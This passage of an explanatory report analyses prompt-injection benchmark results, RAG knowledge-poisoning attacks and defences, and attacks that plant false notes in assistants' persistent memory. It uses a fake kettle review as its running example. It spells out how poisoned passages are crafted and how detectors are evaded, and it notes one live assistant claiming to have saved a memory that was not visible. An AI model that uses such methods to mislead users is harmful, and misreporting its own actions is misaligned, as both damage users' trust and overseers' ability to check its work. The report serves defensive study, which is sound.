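| Shade, coding, Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | To the scenarios, using earlier models | Injection detectors off / on | 9.26% / 2.05% of attempts |
| Stronger Shade, coding, Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | To the scenarios, using earlier models | Injection detectors off / on | 56.87% / 12.80% of attempts |
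| Shade, computer use, Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | To the scenarios, using earlier models | Injection detectors off / on | 0.07% / 0.07% of attempts |
| Browser test, Fable 5.1 | 10 per scenario | No, attacks developed on Opus 4.7 | Off / detectors and action checks on | 2.64% / 0% of attempts |

OpenAI reports the GPT-Red result as a 99.79% success rate for the defender, which the table converts to an attack success rate. The injection detectors are separate programs that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

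In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor says that its attacks work on leading models from every provider, and that no other benchmark it knows of has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from finding them, but a successful attack is still evidence.

### Why the figures don't form a ranking

Fable 5.1's scores without injection detectors range from 0.07% to 56.87%. Both extremes come from tests using versions of Shade with 200 attempts per scenario. The agent works through screenshots and mouse clicks in the computer-use test and writes code in the other. Anthropic considers the stronger coding attacker much more powerful than a realistic one, because Gray Swan optimised it on the same 40 scenarios used in the test.

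Changing the attacker can reverse which of two models looks safer. Attacks by the older version of Shade succeeded 2.68% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 9.26% of the time against Fable 5.1. On the same 40 scenarios, attacks by the stronger version succeeded 90.93% of the time against Opus 5 and 56.87% of the time against Fable 5.1.

The 56.87% also combines results from two models, because Anthropic runs a classifier that passes some cybersecurity requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests in this test went to the older model, and the attack succeeded on nearly 90% of those. It succeeded on none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the classifier didn't divide the requests at random, and it may have diverted the ones that would have been most dangerous for Fable 5.1.

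The type of task mattered just as much for an earlier model. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test with 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

These figures also depend on the counting rules. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% across the whole competition. Counting only the 67,634 attempts that participants chose to submit for judging gives 12.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reported attack success rate is 8.5% because roughly half of those attempts failed the other criteria, such as hiding the attack from the user.

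The Gray Swan benchmark is the closest thing to a fair comparison between developers. Both cards report the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds, which was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But the cards use slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards. Anthropic also says that models tend to do worse if they were targets in the competitions that supplied the attacks, and it reports only models that were not targets. The gap is large enough that Fable 5.1 probably does resist these particular attacks better, but the results don't establish that it is eight times safer.

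### Can better training solve the problem?

Training can greatly reduce how often injections succeed. In 2025, Google DeepMind trained Gemini on realistic scenarios in which an automated attacker planted injections, and rewarded it for carrying out the user's original request. Google reported little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. One adaptive attack, which repeatedly keeps its most promising wordings and discards the rest, had succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario. It succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek.

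More recent gains are larger. OpenAI used its automated attacker in training, and the defender's success rate on OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, cutting failures by a factor of about 18. That test resembles the training, so the result on Gray Swan's outside benchmark is more convincing. On that benchmark, the chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, though some of that improvement could come from the safeguards that were switched on during the test.

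Anthropic reports that, on requests each model answered itself without the fallback, attacks from the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 1.43% of the time against Fable 5 and 0.07% against Fable 5.1. The competition also suggests that a developer's training recipe matters more than a model's general ability. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

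Training on more attacks doesn't always help, though. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B, then trained separate copies of it on each tool's successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, yet the copy trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four setups. In its worst result, it failed on 19 of 40 difficult tasks when it faced unfamiliar attacks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

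The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection taught the model little new. They built a system called PIPETTE that rewards an attacker for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Qwen3-4B trained this way also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original model, 64.95% compared with 61.86%. But attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

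One argument that the problem is inherent is that stronger attackers often reverse gains in robustness. Opus 5's failure rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when Gray Swan trained the Shade attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The older fallback model handled some of those requests, but Anthropic confirms that attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself. A low failure rate can therefore mean either that a model is robust or that it hasn't yet faced a strong enough attack.

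The competition's successful attacks also had a lot in common. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign of a general weakness in how models learn to follow instructions, and they recommend defences outside the model that restrict what an agent can do. But a shared weakness could also come from similar training methods, in which case better training might remove it.

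David C's argument doesn't depend on any of these rates. Models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, so training can only add a learned one. Nobody can guarantee that a learned distinction will hold the way a parameterised query guarantees that a customer's name won't run as a command. It could still become reliable, since models make many other distinctions very accurately without a formal rule.

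Testing can't supply that guarantee. If an attack fails in all of n independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered without a failure, that is:

3 ÷ 2,826 ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11%

Even this limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and a real attacker can try others. The evidence supports using training to make injection rarer and harder, but it doesn't yet justify relying on training alone to protect something valuable that an agent can access.

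## How does a false document become an AI system's answer?

The kettle company's invented review can change the model's answer just by entering the context, without giving the model any instruction. Planting it is a form of knowledge poisoning, which means adding or altering documents in a collection that a RAG system searches. The attack can work as soon as the system indexes the document.

### How a search chooses what the model reads

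A RAG system prepares its collection in advance. It splits the documents into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system converts it into a vector as well and scores every passage against it. A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

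score(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Here q is the question's vector, d is the passage's vector and n is the length of each list. The system copies the k passages with the highest scores into the context, and the model writes its answer from them.

Suppose a shopper asks which kettle lasts longest. The vectors in this example are invented and have only two numbers each to keep the arithmetic short. The question's vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the endurance test's is (0.7, 0.5), so the test scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.86.

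| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent endurance test | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.86 |
| Repair shop's records | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.78 |
| Buying guide | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.72 |
| Fake review, first draft | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.62 |
| Descaling instructions | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.58 |
| Fake review with the question copied in | (0.8, 0.55) | 0.97 |

The first draft of the fake review ranks fourth, so if k is 3, the model never receives it. The company then copies the shopper's question into the review. That moves the review's vector close to the question's and raises the review's score to 0.97, so it now ranks first and replaces the buying guide in the context. But the context still includes the endurance test and the repair records, and the model may rely on those instead.

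A planted document therefore has to meet two conditions. The search must fetch it, and the model must then adopt its claim:

P(success) = P(fetched) × P(adopted, given that it was fetched)

If the search fetches the review for 90% of shoppers and the model repeats the claim in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 45% of the time. The same conditions apply to persistent memory that a system searches this way.

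The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer.

### Five planted texts among five

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, avoided this conflict by building each planted text from two parts. In the simpler version of their attack, the first part is a copy of the question, which makes the search likely to retrieve the text. The second is a statement of about 30 words that presents the false answer as fact. A language model writes the statement, and the attacker checks that a model given only that statement as context produces the false answer. It took about two attempts to get a statement that passed this check. The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model or language model the target system uses.

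The team chose 100 questions from each of three standard question sets and planted five texts per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. Against a system running Google's PaLM 2, the simpler attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia. It succeeded on 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across all eight models they tried, the success rate ranged from 88% to 99%.

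They also tested each part alone. On Natural Questions, the search always fetched texts that contained only the copied question, but these produced the false answer just 3% of the time. When the planted texts contained only the false statements, the search fetched about half of them and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the false statements succeeded every time without the copied question.

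The main objection to these results is that the attacker planted five passages per question and the system fetched only five. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, rebuilt the Natural Questions attack and found that planted texts filled all five places for 86 of 100 questions, which left the model no genuine evidence to weigh. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, argues that such a test measures whether a model follows a context the attacker controls, not how well it handles conflicting sources.

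The objection limits what the 97% figure shows, but the attack is still realistic. A company that can post one fake review can often post five, and there may be few honest passages about an obscure product. For a popular subject with many good sources, a harder test is more informative.

### One document among honest ones

CorruptRAG, a later attack, plants a single text per question. The text contains the question, describes the correct answer as a common but outdated belief, and presents the false answer as the latest information. One version uses a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite the template in the style of an encyclopedia. According to Korn, its developers reported success rates of 97% for the template version and 95% for the rewritten version on the Natural Questions dataset.

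The planted passage gives the model a reason to discount honest passages by claiming that other sources are outdated. Disagreement from nine other passages would ordinarily be strong evidence against the planted one, but a model that accepts the claim can attribute the disagreement to outdated information.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) extended the idea. Its planted text acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that supposedly changed it and attributes the new answer to several authorities. With one document per question, the attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time against four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one document, succeeded 30% to 46% of the time on Natural Questions.

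Those tests used very small collections. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues searched 115 to 127 clean passages and 100 poisoned ones, so almost half the collection was poisoned. On average, 47% of the retrieved passages were poisoned, though many of these were about other questions. The success rates also varied between runs. In the main test with Llama 3 8B and Natural Questions, ToxicRAG succeeded 88% of the time, but in a later comparison of embedding models, it succeeded 71% of the time with the same nominal settings. That 17-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's biggest lead over the best rival attack in the main tests, which was 11 points.

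### What happens when there is more honest evidence

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks and seven defences. Some of the team also developed CorruptRAG. They ran the attacks on five standard question sets, then on expanded versions with more passages that supported the correct answers. These are the success rates on Natural Questions:

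| Attack | Standard collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, simpler version | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% | 50% | 20% |

The extra passages take up places in the context, so fewer planted texts get in. The results show that the rewritten version of CorruptRAG remained effective, not the template version, as the paper's summary states. Even on the large expansion of MS-MARCO, the rewritten version succeeded 44% of the time.

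An operator can therefore protect an important question by collecting several good sources on it, although this takes work for each subject. It also helps if the attacker can't write to all of them. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) tested an attack that spreads a false claim over five plausible documents, each offering only weak support. The tests covered 108 combinations of question set, search method, model and other settings. Adding an unpoisoned second copy of the database lowered the attack's average success rate by 8.4 percentage points. Poisoning the second copy as well raised the rate by 11.0 points.

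Fetching more passages, unlike adding honest ones, can help the attack. In Pereira and colleagues' tests, raising k, the number of passages fetched, from 2 to 5 increased the success rate by 7.6 points, because more of the weak documents could appear together. They also report that these documents look less suspicious than directly poisoned ones, but their measure of suspicion gives the most weight to direct mentions of the false claim, and the attack is designed to spread that claim thinly across documents.

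### The same model in four designs

Korn tested four RAG system designs to see whether the design changes how easily one planted passage misleads the system. All four used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the same 921 questions from Natural Questions. Korn kept only questions for which an ordinary search placed correct evidence among the top ten passages, so the correct answer was available.

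The plain design searches once and gives the model ten passages. The agent design lets the model decide when to search, reword its queries and look up particular documents. In the debate design, MADAM-RAG, ten copies of the model each receive one passage and answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own. Another copy then writes the final answer. The recursive design runs a broad search and collects every passage from the Wikipedia articles it finds, typically about 2,600 passages. The model then writes code to inspect and compare them.

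For each question, Korn prepared two poisoned passages supporting the same false answer, an ordinary false passage and the rewritten version of CorruptRAG, and tested them separately. The attack columns below cover only questions that the design answered correctly without an attack. The ordinary-passage column also leaves out cases where the search didn't fetch the passage.

| Design | Correct without an attack | Success of the ordinary false passage | Success of CorruptRAG |
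|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Korn notes that five of the seven defences in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark reduced CorruptRAG's success by less than the 58-point spread between the plain and recursive designs. Rewording the user's question, for example, lowered the success rate only from 88% to 83%.

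However, the recursive design takes a median of 79.5 seconds per answer, compared with 11.0 for the agent and 6.4 for the plain design. It also reads about 260 times as many passages as the plain design, so Korn's experiment can't show whether its advantage comes from the extra honest evidence, the way it compares passages, or both.

### Why wording mattered more than retrieval

CorruptRAG could have beaten the ordinary passage simply by reaching the context more often. The search fetched its text for almost every question, whereas it fetched the ordinary passage about 61.5% of the time in every design except the recursive one. To separate the two effects, Korn looked at the questions for which the search fetched both passages:

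content effect = CorruptRAG's success − ordinary passage's success, on those questions

retrieval effect = overall difference in success − content effect

In the plain design, CorruptRAG succeeded on 83.0% of all 921 questions and the ordinary passage on 32.8%, a difference of 50.2 points. When both passages were in the context, CorruptRAG still did 32.2 points better. This is the effect of the passage's content, and retrieval accounts for the other 18.0 points. Content accounted for 30.2 of 34.5 points in the agent design and 8.2 of 8.4 in the recursive design. In the debate design, the content effect was −1.8 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

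Searching again seems to help the agent against an ordinary false passage, because it can find several sources that contradict the passage. Against CorruptRAG, those sources can look like the outdated ones described in the planted warning. When the agent answered incorrectly, 63% of its responses repeated wording typical of the attack, compared with 34% for the plain design. Some of this difference may arise because the agent describes its search as it goes, which gives it more chances to repeat what it found.

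The content effect covers everything that differs between the two texts, including the copied question. Zou and colleagues suspected that copying the question also makes a model more likely to adopt the false answer. Persuasive wording most likely explains the large effects, but testing the same wording without the copied question would give stronger evidence.

### Why non-answers complicate the comparison

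The debate design failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack. It gave several answers without choosing among them for 29.6% and no real answer for 11.7%. A low rate of wrong answers under attack is therefore weak evidence that debate protects a system, because this version often gave no definite answer.

Korn's counts also show that "success" was different for the debate design, where it usually meant that the response mentioned the false answer without choosing it. An attack counted as successful if the response contained the attacker's answer and didn't settle on the correct one. CorruptRAG met this definition on 478 of 921 questions, but a language model acting as judge labelled only 14 of the debate design's responses incorrect, so at least 464 of the 478 responses can't have chosen the false answer.

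The judge labelled 668 of the plain design's responses incorrect, 270 of the agent's and 269 of the recursive design's. The last two counts are nearly equal, so most of the gap between those two designs' success rates comes from the agent's hedged responses. Whether hedging counts as a failure depends on the use. A shopper who learns that sources disagree can look further, but a system that has to order a kettle needs a single answer.

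Debate may still be a good idea. Korn's version used a different model from the original and showed each copy the others' full answers instead of the summaries the original design calls for. Its results on clean questions were far worse than those reported for the original. Its near-zero content effect suggests that discussion can strip out persuasive wording, but Korn's version lacked a reliable way to choose between the remaining answers.

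### Attacks that block an answer

Sometimes an attacker wants a system to give no answer rather than a wrong one. For example, a manufacturer whose kettles have a dangerous fault might want assistants to say they don't know of any faults. In these attacks, which researchers call jamming or denial of service, the attacker plants documents that cause the system to refuse to answer a question. Users may assume that the collection just lacks the information.

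Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks meant to stop a system from answering questions chosen by the attacker. On the Natural Questions dataset, these attacks succeeded 59% to 87% of the time, but only 1% to 5% of the time after the medium expansion, which added correct passages to the collection. Three other attacks targeted any question containing a trigger, such as a company's name. They succeeded 99%, 35% and 0% of the time on the standard collection, and the most successful one relied on the attacker knowing both the collection and the search system.

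Blocking also seems easier to prevent than false answers. In the benchmark, defences that change the model's instructions or how the system retrieves passages worked against blocking but gave only limited protection against targeted false answers.

### Rerankers and word filters

Many commercial systems already have a component that helps, called a reranker. This second model reads the question together with each candidate passage, which is slower than comparing vectors but more precise. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the first search fetched 100 candidates and the reranker kept five. The team trained the reranker on ordinary questions and documents, with no examples of attacks.

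With Llama 3 8B and Natural Questions, the reranker cut the success rate of CorruptRAG's template from 85.8% to 3.0%. The rate for its rewritten version fell from 85.0% to 27.2%, and the rate for PoisonedRAG fell from 72.6% to 34.8%. Some of the protection may come from another step, because the system also added the question to every candidate document before reranking, which cancels the advantage of copying the question into a poisoned document.

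The team then designed an attack for systems with rerankers. Fluent, tightly focused false passages succeeded 63.0% of the time. An attacker who could also inspect the reranker reached 72.2% by changing about five characters per text. Two published defences lowered that rate but slowed the system, which had taken 3.4 minutes to answer 100 questions. RobustRAG cut the rate to 69.2% and took 25.3 minutes, while TrustRAG cut it to 48.0% and took 16.8 minutes. A reranker is still worth having because it improves ordinary answers and stops crude attacks.

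Another approach is to reject passages that share too many words with the question. In November, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* that good evidence often shares those words too. They scored the quality of search results from 0 to 1. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, a filter that rejected only near-complete overlap removed every text containing the full question and lowered the quality of clean searches from 0.465 to 0.440. On the medical set NFCorpus, it halved the quality, from 0.267 to 0.134.

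Attackers can also get past that filter by copying less of the question. Poisoned text containing four words from the question still got through for 78.0% of SciFact queries. A stricter filter reduced this to 5.3%, but it also lowered the quality of clean searches to 0.082, which would make the system almost useless.

### Why a good detector can miss nearly everything

A query-time detector gives each fetched passage a suspicion score and blocks passages that score above a threshold. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with its AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned passage scores higher than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

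AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose clean passages score between 0.01 and 0.10, poisoned ones score about 0.90, and the defender sets the threshold at 0.50. The detector catches every poisoned passage. If an attacker edits the poisoned passages so that they score 0.30, they still rank above every clean passage, so the AUROC is still 1, but the detector misses all of them.

Kumar and Sahaym found a less extreme version of this in October 2026. Their detector had learned to treat short medical passages as suspicious, so they padded the poison to normal length with shuffled words. The AUROC was still 0.953, but the detector missed 98.6% of the poison at its fixed threshold. A threshold that blocked 5% of clean passages would have reduced the misses to 32.1%.

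Choosing a better threshold in advance is difficult because the defender doesn't know how the next attacker will edit the text. In a similar test with padding from ordinary prose, Kumar and Sahaym reset the threshold using only clean passages. The detector still missed 75.0% of the poisoned passages, down from 98.3%. When they removed the copied question as well as the length difference, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, and no threshold could have helped. But that much editing also weakened the attack, because the search then fetched only 18% of the poisoned medical passages for their intended questions.

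Published detectors have a related weakness. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt one called RAGuard, and it missed 19.1% of the original PoisonedRAG texts. After they deleted the copied question and changed nothing else, it missed 76.3%, and the search still fetched 93% of the edited texts. They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used poison containing the copied question, so high scores in those tests may show only that a detector recognises how one research team builds its poison. Twelve of the 21 didn't report how many clean passages the detector blocked at its working threshold.

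TrustRAG worked much better when the poisoned passages didn't contain a copy of the question. It looks for groups of very similar passages, and it removed at least 98% of the poisoned ones from sets of ten candidates, with or without the copied question. But PoisonedRAG plants five similar texts per question, and a single-document attack wouldn't create such a group. When TrustRAG filtered only the top five passages, it removed all five for 84 of 100 questions, which stops the false answer from reaching the user but leaves the model without any evidence.

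### Small models and known questions

Most of these experiments used small models. Yang and colleagues' main tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their plain system with Llama 3 8B answered only 33.4% of Natural Questions correctly before any attack. Korn's comparison used a more capable model, GPT-5-mini, but no others. None of the studies tested a leading model of late 2026.

Larger models aren't necessarily harder to mislead. Pereira and colleagues' attack succeeded 8.8 percentage points more often against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters, than against Llama 4 Scout, partly because the OpenAI model declined to answer less often. Korn cites a finding from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark that systems using Claude were markedly more resistant than others. The models' training may matter more than their size.

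The attacks that produced false answers also relied on knowing the target question. A real attacker has to guess how people will phrase it. Sung and colleagues' results suggest that a rough guess is often enough to get planted text into the search results. For 162 long SciFact queries, five planted texts containing two randomly chosen words from the query reached the top ten results 39.5% of the time. With four words, the figure was 89.5%. Sung and colleagues didn't test whether a model would then adopt a false claim.

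Nearly all the questions had short factual answers, which make success easy to measure. Korn found that questions with very short answers tended to be vulnerable in every design, while attacks more often failed on questions with longer answers in several parts. A request for a good kettle has no single correct answer, and a planted review could influence the recommendation without contradicting any fact. Tests on fixed research collections also can't show how well manipulated pages would work in live AI search.

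GPT-5-mini had probably learned many of the correct answers during training, so some of its correct responses under attack may have come from memory rather than from weighing the passages. It would not be able to rely on memory for a new product, such as a kettle that went on sale last week.

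## How does outside text get into an assistant's persistent memory?

The kettle company can plant a fake review only in a collection it can write to. It can't write directly to the memory of a customer's assistant, so it has to get the assistant to save the false note. The company has a way to reach the assistant because much of what the assistant handles comes from outsiders.

An assistant's persistent memory is a small, private retrieval collection, and prompt injection is one way to write to it. Like poisoned training data, a planted note can keep changing answers long after the attack, but it does so through the context and doesn't change the model's weights. The same model therefore behaves normally for a user whose memory doesn't contain the note.

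### How assistants save and recall notes

ChatGPT and several other assistants give the model a memory tool. The model selects what to save and outputs a tool call containing a note, which the software stores. Other systems use a separate memory manager, such as the open-source Mem0, in which a language model extracts short factual statements from the conversation. Many agents also summarize long sessions, a step called compaction, and save the summary when the context is nearly full or the session ends.

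Systems also recall their notes in different ways. According to *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT places every saved memory in the context, whereas Mem0 fetches the notes most similar to the user's question. Of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when it calls a search tool.

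Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write the two steps as formulas that cover all these designs:

write: Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

read: cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

In the write step, the function U combines the existing memory, Mₜ₋₁, with τₜ, the record of session t, to produce the updated memory, Mₜ. The record includes the user's request, the agent's actions and any tool results. U may add a note, merge several notes or rewrite an old one. In the read step, the function ρ uses the user's new request, xₜ, to select the stored material, cₜ, that goes into the context.

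Suppose the agent reads a false sentence on a web page during session 5, so that the sentence becomes part of τ₅. If U keeps it, it also becomes part of M₅, and ρ can return it in any later session. By then the page is no longer in the context, and Dash and colleagues found that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from.

The chance that the whole attack works has one more factor than it does for a planted document:

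P(success) = P(saved) × P(fetched, given that it was saved) × P(used, given that it was fetched)

An injection rate measures only how often planted notes are saved to memory. If a system saves 90% of planted notes, fetches half of the saved notes when they would matter, and acts on half of the notes it fetches, the attack succeeds 22.5% of the time.

### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues identify four write channels, which differ in what starts the write and what determines the note's content. The kettle examples are invented.

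| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the note | Kettle example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text telling the agent to save something | The instruction itself | A product page tells the assistant to record that its user prefers the brand |
| Standing policy | Content that seems to fit a rule in the system prompt, such as saving relevant information | The model's judgement | A buying guide presents the kettle as the standard choice for hard water |
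| Compaction | A nearly full context or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model | Several pages repeat the same praise, so the summary treats it as important |
| Experience turned into a procedure | A finished task that looks reusable | The model's judgement | A shopping task succeeds after a visit to the company's website, and the agent saves that visit as a step |

Some companies have tried the explicit channel with "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The last channel exists only in agents that write their own skills, which are sets of instructions they can load for similar tasks. A false skill can do more damage than a false fact because the agent follows it step by step.

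Dash and colleagues trace these channels to nine structural weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of where information came from. Two more are in developers' prompts, where policies about what to save are vague and summarising prompts usually lack an instruction to treat outside material differently from the user's own words.

The other five are in the surrounding software:

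- Text from every source shares one context.
- Nothing checks a note between the decision to save it and its storage.
- An outsider can influence when compaction happens, because long documents fill the context.
- Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it.
- Some agents refine their skills after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as sound, including a planted one.

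Developers could address most of the prompt and software weaknesses without a better model.

### The same model in two agents

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 test cases, to measure the effect of these weaknesses. They ran OpenClaw and Hermes with the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and default settings. The table shows how often each kind of attack got the attacker's note, or a paraphrase of it, into memory.

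| Attack | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to save | 18.25% | 42.67% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.89% | 76.00% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10% | 85.17% |
| False fact that fits the saving policy | 8.33% | 64.50% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.67% | 73.33% |
| Planted step in a new skill | Not applicable | 58.33% |
| Average | 34.25% | 66.67% |

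Since both agents used the same model, the differences come from the rest of their design. Hermes has a more permissive saving policy and compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, or a few hundred words. The gap is widest for plain false facts, which Hermes saved almost eight times as often as the other agent. Its designers made it save freely to improve its performance on long tasks, but saving freely also makes it easier to poison.

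Dash and colleagues conclude that attacks with recognisable commands or patterns work better on OpenClaw than attacks that look like ordinary content. This holds on average, but explicit commands did worse than invented records of past successes. A command that waits for the user's agreement worked far better than an immediate one, perhaps because the agent treats an ordinary "yes" as permission.

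The benchmark used only one model. For email, Slack and web browsing, it also supplied the attack in a labelled block, with an instruction to treat the contents as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch the attack with a tool. An agent without that warning might save more of the content to memory.

### One template, 700 documents

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the same attack on different models. Each of their 700 test cases paired a document with an attacker's goal. The documents came from 15 sources, such as news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 cases, the goal was to change the assistant's behaviour, for example by making it treat a certain brand of drink as the user's preference. In the other 200, the goal was to make the assistant take certain actions, such as always uploading exported files to a particular site. An attack counted as successful only if the saved note kept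 the attacker's intended meaning.

Every attack used a reusable template with a slot for the false memory. One copy of a model proposed wordings, another criticised the failures, and the team tried the results on a third model. They chose the final version by testing it on two older Claude models. This process did not use any of the six models in the main experiment.

With a memory tool, the model itself decided what to save. With a memory manager, a separate model did so after the reply.

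| Model | Tool, behaviour | Tool, action | Manager, behaviour | Manager, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

GPT-5.5 saved almost every false memory about behaviour and most of those about actions. Sonnet 4.6 saved nearly two-thirds of those about behaviour but only about one in fifteen of those about actions. When an attack on Sonnet failed, the model often refused openly, so the user at least learned that something was wrong with the document. Other models more often ignored the planted text without mentioning it.

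Commercial manipulation, the kettle company's aim, was among the easiest goals to plant, while sending out private data was among the harder ones. The attack also worked about as well when the surrounding document was in one of 20 languages other than English.

The results for the memory manager are surprising because it never received the document, only the user's question and the assistant's reply. The false claim could reach the manager only if the assistant repeated it, for example while answering a question about the document. Once in the reply, the claim looked like part of the conversation. This extra step lowered the rate for every model, but a manager that never reads outside documents can still save false claims from them.

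These rates depend on the attack as well as the model. The team also tried an existing method that places the false memory in an invented user review. Against models with a memory tool, it planted behaviour goals 4.2% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 79.0% for DeepSeek. A test using only that attack would have made GPT-5.5 look very safe. All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the figures may not apply to current models.

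### How much the setup matters

An assistant's setup includes its system prompt, its memory tool and the way the software presents documents and stored memories. Pulipaka and colleagues built setups that imitated those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then ran each company's model in all three. They used 100 pairs, half with behaviour goals and half with action goals.

| Model | GPT-style setup | Claude-style setup | Gemini-style setup |
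|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 was the most vulnerable of the three models in the main experiment with a memory tool, but the most resistant in either of the other companies' setups. Its 99.8% rate in the main experiment therefore doesn't show that the model can't resist the attack.

The model still matters. In the GPT-style setup, Sonnet saved 98% of the false memories about behaviour but 56% of those about actions, while Gemini saved 96% and 100%. Sonnet's lower rate for actions seems to come partly from its training. But the overall gap between the two models fell from 44 percentage points when each ran in its own company's setup to 21 when both ran in the GPT-style one.

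The experiment can't show which part of a setup provides the protection, because each swap changed everything at once. The protection may come from marking the document's boundaries, since the GPT-style setup inserted documents as raw text while the others wrapped them in a recognisable format. Another possible source is the Claude-style system prompt, which warned about malicious content in memory. The setups were also imitations. The team reconstructed some prompts from leaked or inferred text and had to add a memory tool to the Gemini-style setup.

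### What 24 out of 25 means

To find out how well the imitations matched real products, Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 attacks on each of four live assistants. The attacks succeeded 24 times on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude, 22 on Kimi and 16 on Gemini. Gemini sometimes said it had saved a memory when none was visible, and sometimes said it couldn't save memories at all.

The team chose attacks that had already worked in its own tests, so these results aren't injection rates. If the imitation were perfect, nearly all of the attacks would work again. On ChatGPT and Claude, 24 of 25 attacks worked on each, although attacks had worked far less often on Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiment.

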